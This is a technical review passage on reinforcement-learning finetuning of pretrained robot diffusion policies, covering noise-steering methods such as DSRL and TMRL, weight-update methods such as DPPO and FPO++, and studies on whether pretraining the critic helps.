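*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, which freezes the pretrained policy and trains a small second policy to choose the starting noise for the pretrained one. As in DICE-RL, the same observation and starting noise always produce the same movement. DSRL treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so almost any RL algorithm can train the small policy without access to the large one's weights.

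If one in 500 random noise vectors leads to the right grasp, best-of-N needs hundreds of draws to find that grasp each time, whereas DSRL can learn which noise vectors work and select one directly. But if every noise vector leads to nearly the same grasp, neither method can produce a substantially different one.

Many noise vectors often lead to similar movements, and DSRL uses this overlap to learn from fewer samples. It trains one critic on real movements and another on noise vectors. To train the noise critic, DSRL passes random noise through the frozen policy and uses the first critic's score for the resulting movement as the target. The noise critic can then score noise that the robot has never tried. Without this training method, DSRL needed about twice as many samples on the Square task.

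On a physical arm, a policy cloned from ten demonstrations put a cube into a bowl in 2 of 10 trials, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 episodes of DSRL. RLPD, an RL method that mixes recorded data into each training batch, never succeeded. π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials before DSRL and in 18 of 20 after 80 episodes. On a simulated household task, DSRL raised π0's success rate from about 20% to about 100%, while a residual method and a method that chose among π0's own movements brought no significant improvement.

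On the Can task, two policy networks of different sizes had almost the same success rate before RL, but DSRL improved the larger one faster. Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that the larger network had captured more varied behaviour, though the experiment didn't measure this. DSRL also worked on this task with policies trained on demonstrations by operators of different skill. It did worse at first only with the policy from the least skilled group, which soon caught up.

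DSRL did about equally well from policies trained for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 epochs. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that earlier checkpoints are better for finetuning. But their main runs ended at 800 epochs, so all three policies here may already have lost most of the coverage that long training removes, though epochs on datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable. The Can task may also be too easy to show a difference.

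### Updating the policy's weights

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need the probability that the policy gave a successful action before they can make that action more likely. A diffusion policy doesn't directly provide this probability, because many denoising paths can lead to the same movement. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) treats each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step draws from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so its probability has a simple formula, and PPO can make the steps that led to success more likely. DPPO often needs to train only the last few steps, such as the last 10 of 20.

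DPPO explores close to the demonstrations because each denoising step adds noise and then pulls the movement back towards what the policy has learned. This helped on the two-arm task Transport, where DPPO exceeded 90% success when given the simulator's exact state. With camera images, DPPO also improved greatly, while a simpler policy that adds noise only to its final action stayed at 0%.

The same habit can limit DPPO. Starting from policies cloned from incomplete kitchen demonstrations, it did not reach near-perfect success. On one furniture-assembly task it did slightly worse than the simpler policy, perhaps because the task required bolder exploration. Ren and colleagues therefore expect DPPO to help most when pretraining covers the relevant ways of succeeding. Without pretraining, they found that DPPO performed about as well as the simpler policy, but *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies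 with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) reports that it can do worse than standard RL on a simple network when both start from random weights.

FPO++ avoids computing probabilities altogether. It measures the usual pretraining loss on each movement the robot has made, using several samples of random noise, and then uses

exp(loss before the update − loss after the update)

where PPO would use the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Lowering the loss on a successful movement therefore does the same job as making it more likely. FPO++ limits the change separately for each noise sample, whereas the earlier FPO limited only the average over all of them.

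DPPO failed on the Can policy that succeeded 71% of the time when denoising started from zero noise, but only 10% of the time when it started from random noise. The better clone succeeded 96% of the time with zero noise and 64% with random noise. RL explores with random noise, so a developer who tested the weaker policy only with zero noise would have overestimated how good a starting point it was. DPPO also adds noise at every denoising step during training, which left DPPO with even fewer successes to learn from.

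Extra noise hurts a weak policy more than a strong one. Suppose a task takes 20 correct movements in a row. A policy that gets each movement right 98% of the time completes the task in 67% of attempts, and one that gets each right 89% of the time completes it in 10%. If exploration noise lowers both per-movement rates by nine percentage points, the stronger policy still succeeds in about 10% of attempts, but the weaker one in only about 1%.

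Yi and colleagues used their own adaptations of DPPO in this test, so they also ran the original DPPO code, starting from a policy with 76% success on Can. DPPO trained stably, but FPO++ learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. FPO++ also finished with a higher success rate on Square, although it started from a policy with 29% success and DPPO started from one with 38%. They report that DPPO often failed when it started from weak policies, but they analyse only Can in detail.

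On an easy enough task, updating the weights can work without a cloned policy. A policy trained with FPO++ lifted a block in 73% of attempts, even though the part of its network that produces actions started from random weights and it was rewarded only for success. Its image encoder was pretrained. This result used the same version of FPO++ as finetuning does. A variant that limits how much less likely a poor action can become in one update reached only 7%, probably because it kept the policy too close to its random start.

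### Building adjustable exploration into pretraining

A policy needs some way to reach the right movement before DSRL or a small correction can help. TMRL, the method from Hong and colleagues that adds noise to the policy's inputs during pretraining, extends what the policy can reach. The input c can be the robot's state, a three-dimensional scan of the scene or the internal representation that a large model passes to its action network. TMRL replaces it with

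√ᾱ · c + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The policy also receives the noise level. With no noise, it learns ordinary cloning. At the highest level the input carries almost no information, so the policy learns to produce movements from anywhere in the data. During finetuning, a small second policy chooses the starting noise, as in DSRL, as well as the noise level for the input.

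Hong and colleagues prove that this noise forces the policy to act similarly in similar situations. For two inputs c and c′, the two distributions of actions differ by at most

(average length of w ÷ σ) × (distance between c and c′),

where σ is the size of the noise and w is a standard normal vector. The difference is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the input is a single number, the average length of w is about 0.8, so with σ = 2 two inputs one unit apart give distributions that differ by at most 0.4. A robot in an unfamiliar state therefore has some chance of trying movements it learned in a similar state, though the theorem does not guarantee that they will work there.

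Hong and colleagues finetuned π0 on a long simulated task, where only TMRL made real progress and DSRL kept picking up the same object. They also finetuned it on three tasks with physical arms. One was putting a sausage into a pot, which π0 could not do because it nearly always reached for a carrot. TMRL raised success to nearly 100% within an hour, but DSRL did not learn any of the three. DSRL did work with π0 on the toaster task, probably because π0 already succeeded there a quarter of the time.

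TMRL has drawbacks that DSRL avoids. Hong and colleagues first had to finetune π0 with noisy inputs, which requires access to its weights. They also warn that movements borrowed from other situations can be unsafe, and that TMRL is still too slow for many practical tasks.

### Early evidence on pretraining the value function

Many of these methods also need a critic, which a developer can pretrain too, but GRPO doesn't use one.

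In early robot work, one network served as both critic and policy. Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Never Stop Learning*, trained a network to score possible grasps, and the robot acted by choosing a high-scoring one. They trained it on 580,000 recorded attempts, then on 28,000 more that the robot made using the latest version of the network. They then changed the robot or its surroundings in five ways and finetuned the network on up to 800 new grasps for each change, running 52 finetuning experiments in total.

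The table gives success rates in percent. The last three columns show the results of training on 800 new grasps from three starting points: the pretrained network, random weights, and a network whose image layers had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

| Change | Before finetuning | From the pretrained network | From random weights | From ImageNet features |
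|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard background | 50 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh lighting | 32 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75 | 69 | 0 | 14 |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43 | 98 | 37 | 47 |
| Transparent bottles | 49 | 66 | 27 | 20 |

The pretrained network did best every time. The robot needed to learn how to move as well as how to see, and ImageNet gave it only visual features. But the results varied a lot with the amount of data. With the longer gripper, success was 93% after 25 grasps and only 69% after 800. Julian and colleagues summarise each task by its best result. The experiment also can't show whether pretraining a separate critic is worthwhile, because the same network was both critic and policy, and there was no comparison with a cloned policy.

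In *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, Uchendu and Xiao (2022) finetuned a pretrained policy for a simulated ant-like robot in a maze, starting with a randomly initialised critic. Performance dropped immediately and never recovered, because the policy was learning from the untrained critic's meaningless scores.

Jump-Start RL keeps the pretrained policy fixed as a guide. The guide acts for the first part of each attempt, and a second policy takes over, at first close to the goal. As the second policy improves, it takes over earlier, until it does the whole task. According to the theory in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the number of samples needed grows only polynomially if the guide visits the states that an optimal policy would visit. The guide doesn't need to take the right actions in those states, so this is a weaker requirement on the initial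 policy than the action coverage that posterior behavioural cloning aims for.

### When pretraining the critic does not help

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* tests whether a critic needs pretraining when the policy is already pretrained. On six simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers ran EXPO twice from the same cloned policy, once with a critic pretrained on the demonstrations and once with a randomly initialized one. Pretraining the critic gave little or no improvement and made learning worse on several tasks. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared later. The result was the same with 20 updates per robot step instead of one, and with RLPD instead of EXPO.

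The study's explanation is that a critic's estimates depend on which policy the robot follows after the action. Pretraining produces estimates for the cloned policy, while finetuning needs them for the improved one. Suppose a robot can approach a hole from the side or from above. The clone inserts the peg 50% of the time from the side and 30% of the time from above, but a well-practised policy succeeds 95% of the time from above. A critic pretrained on the clone gives the side approach a higher value, and finetuning has to reverse that ranking.

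To test this, the researchers trained a clone to nearly 100% success and compared its critic with critics from RL policies that had solved the task. They measured how often each critic preferred the RL policy's action to the clone's. The critics differed, but their preferences were fairly close, so the mismatch may be only part of the explanation. The researchers also tried three ways of training the critic towards a better policy using only the recorded data, but none improved these preferences or the final success rate.

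Narrow data probably matters too. A single cloned policy's actions vary so little that its critic learns how good a state is but little about which action is better in that state. The Robomimic demonstrations in the study were also all successes, so the critic had no failures to compare them with.

The proposed remedy, Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE), gives the critic more varied data. The developer trains several more policies on the same demonstrations, runs all of them, and starts training the critic on the recorded attempts when finetuning begins. The researchers added 20 to 200 such attempts per task, of which 10% were failures (30% on Square). After finetuning, IPE's performance was on average 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pretraining. With the number of attempts fixed, collecting them with more policies generally improved success, and five policies did best, so the variety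 of the attempts seems to matter as well as their number. The extra runs would be expensive on a physical robot, and the study tested only small policies in simulation.

### Estimating a critic from the first attempts

Q2RL, from Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, gets a critic from the cloned policy itself. It assumes that the demonstrator takes better actions more often, in the specific sense that π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α), where Q is the critic's score and α is a constant. Taking logarithms and subtracting the average over actions gives

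Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · (log π(a | s) + H(s)),

where V(s) is the average reward that follows from state s and H(s) is the entropy of the policy's actions there. The policy supplies the probability and the entropy. The robot runs the cloned policy a few times, and a network learns V from the rewards that follow.

The assumption can be badly wrong when the best action is rare. Suppose V is 0.6 and the clone takes action 1 in 90% of cases and action 2 in 10%. With α = 1, the value that Dodeja and colleagues use, the formula gives action 1 a score of about 0.82 and action 2 a score of about −1.38. If the only reward is 1 for success, no action's true value can be negative. The formula scores actions by how often the demonstrator chose them, so a rare action gets a very low score even if it works better.

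Q2RL limits the harm by freezing this first critic and using it to score only the clone's actions. A second critic starts as a copy of the first and keeps learning as a new policy trains. At each step, the clone and the new policy each propose an action. The first critic scores the clone's proposal, the second scores the new policy's, and the robot executes the higher-scoring action. In one pipe-fitting task, the robot mostly used the clone to grasp and align the pipe and the new policy to insert it.

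On a physical arm, with 20 trials per method, Q2RL multiplied the success rate of cloned policies by 1.4 on peg insertion, where it reached 100%, by 3.75 on pipe assembly, and by 2 on a kitting task whose objects had moved since the demonstrations. Training took one to two hours of practice. Like Q2RL, IBRL chooses between a clone's action and a new policy's, but it scores both with one randomly initialised critic. When its training data included the demonstrations, IBRL matched Q2RL on peg insertion but failed on the two harder tasks. Without them, it never succeeded at peg insertion.

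### Why the results on critics differ

Uchendu and Xiao found that a random critic can destroy a good policy, but in the EXPO experiments a random critic worked about as well as a pretrained one. One likely reason is that EXPO gives the critic less control over the policy. In Uchendu and Xiao's example, the critic's scores changed the pretrained policy directly. EXPO trains its main policy only by imitation and uses the critic to choose among that policy's movements and make small corrections, so a poor critic does limited damage. Ren and colleagues also saw performance drop at the start of finetuning in several methods that rely on a learned critic, probably because the critics scored the pretrained policy inaccurately.

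The data available during finetuning may matter as much. RLPD does not restrict the new policy to small corrections, yet pretraining its critic did not help either. Both EXPO and RLPD keep the demonstrations in their training data, so even a randomly initialized critic trains on examples of success from the start. IBRL failed on peg insertion without the demonstrations, which fits this explanation.

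Q2RL's results agree with the EXPO experiments more than its use of an estimated critic suggests. Performance was about the same when Dodeja and colleagues started the learning critic from random values instead of the estimated critic, but kept the rule for choosing between the clone and the new policy. They still chose the estimated starting point because it keeps the robot closer to the clone's behaviour early on, which is safer. The estimated critic therefore seems to help mainly as a fixed estimate of how good the clone's actions are. Like IPE's critic, it also learns from the clone's own attempts, including failures, while the pretrained critic in the EXPO experiments learned only from demonstrations.

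The grasping study fits neither pattern because it used its critic as the policy, so starting from random weights meant that neither was pretrained. It also had 580,000 attempts to learn from, while the EXPO experiments had 10 to 100 demonstrations per task. A critic pretrained on as much varied experience as the grasping study had might help a separately pretrained policy, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this. They also didn't test each other's methods, and Q2RL can't yet run on the diffusion policies that the EXPO experiments used, because it needs the probability of each action.
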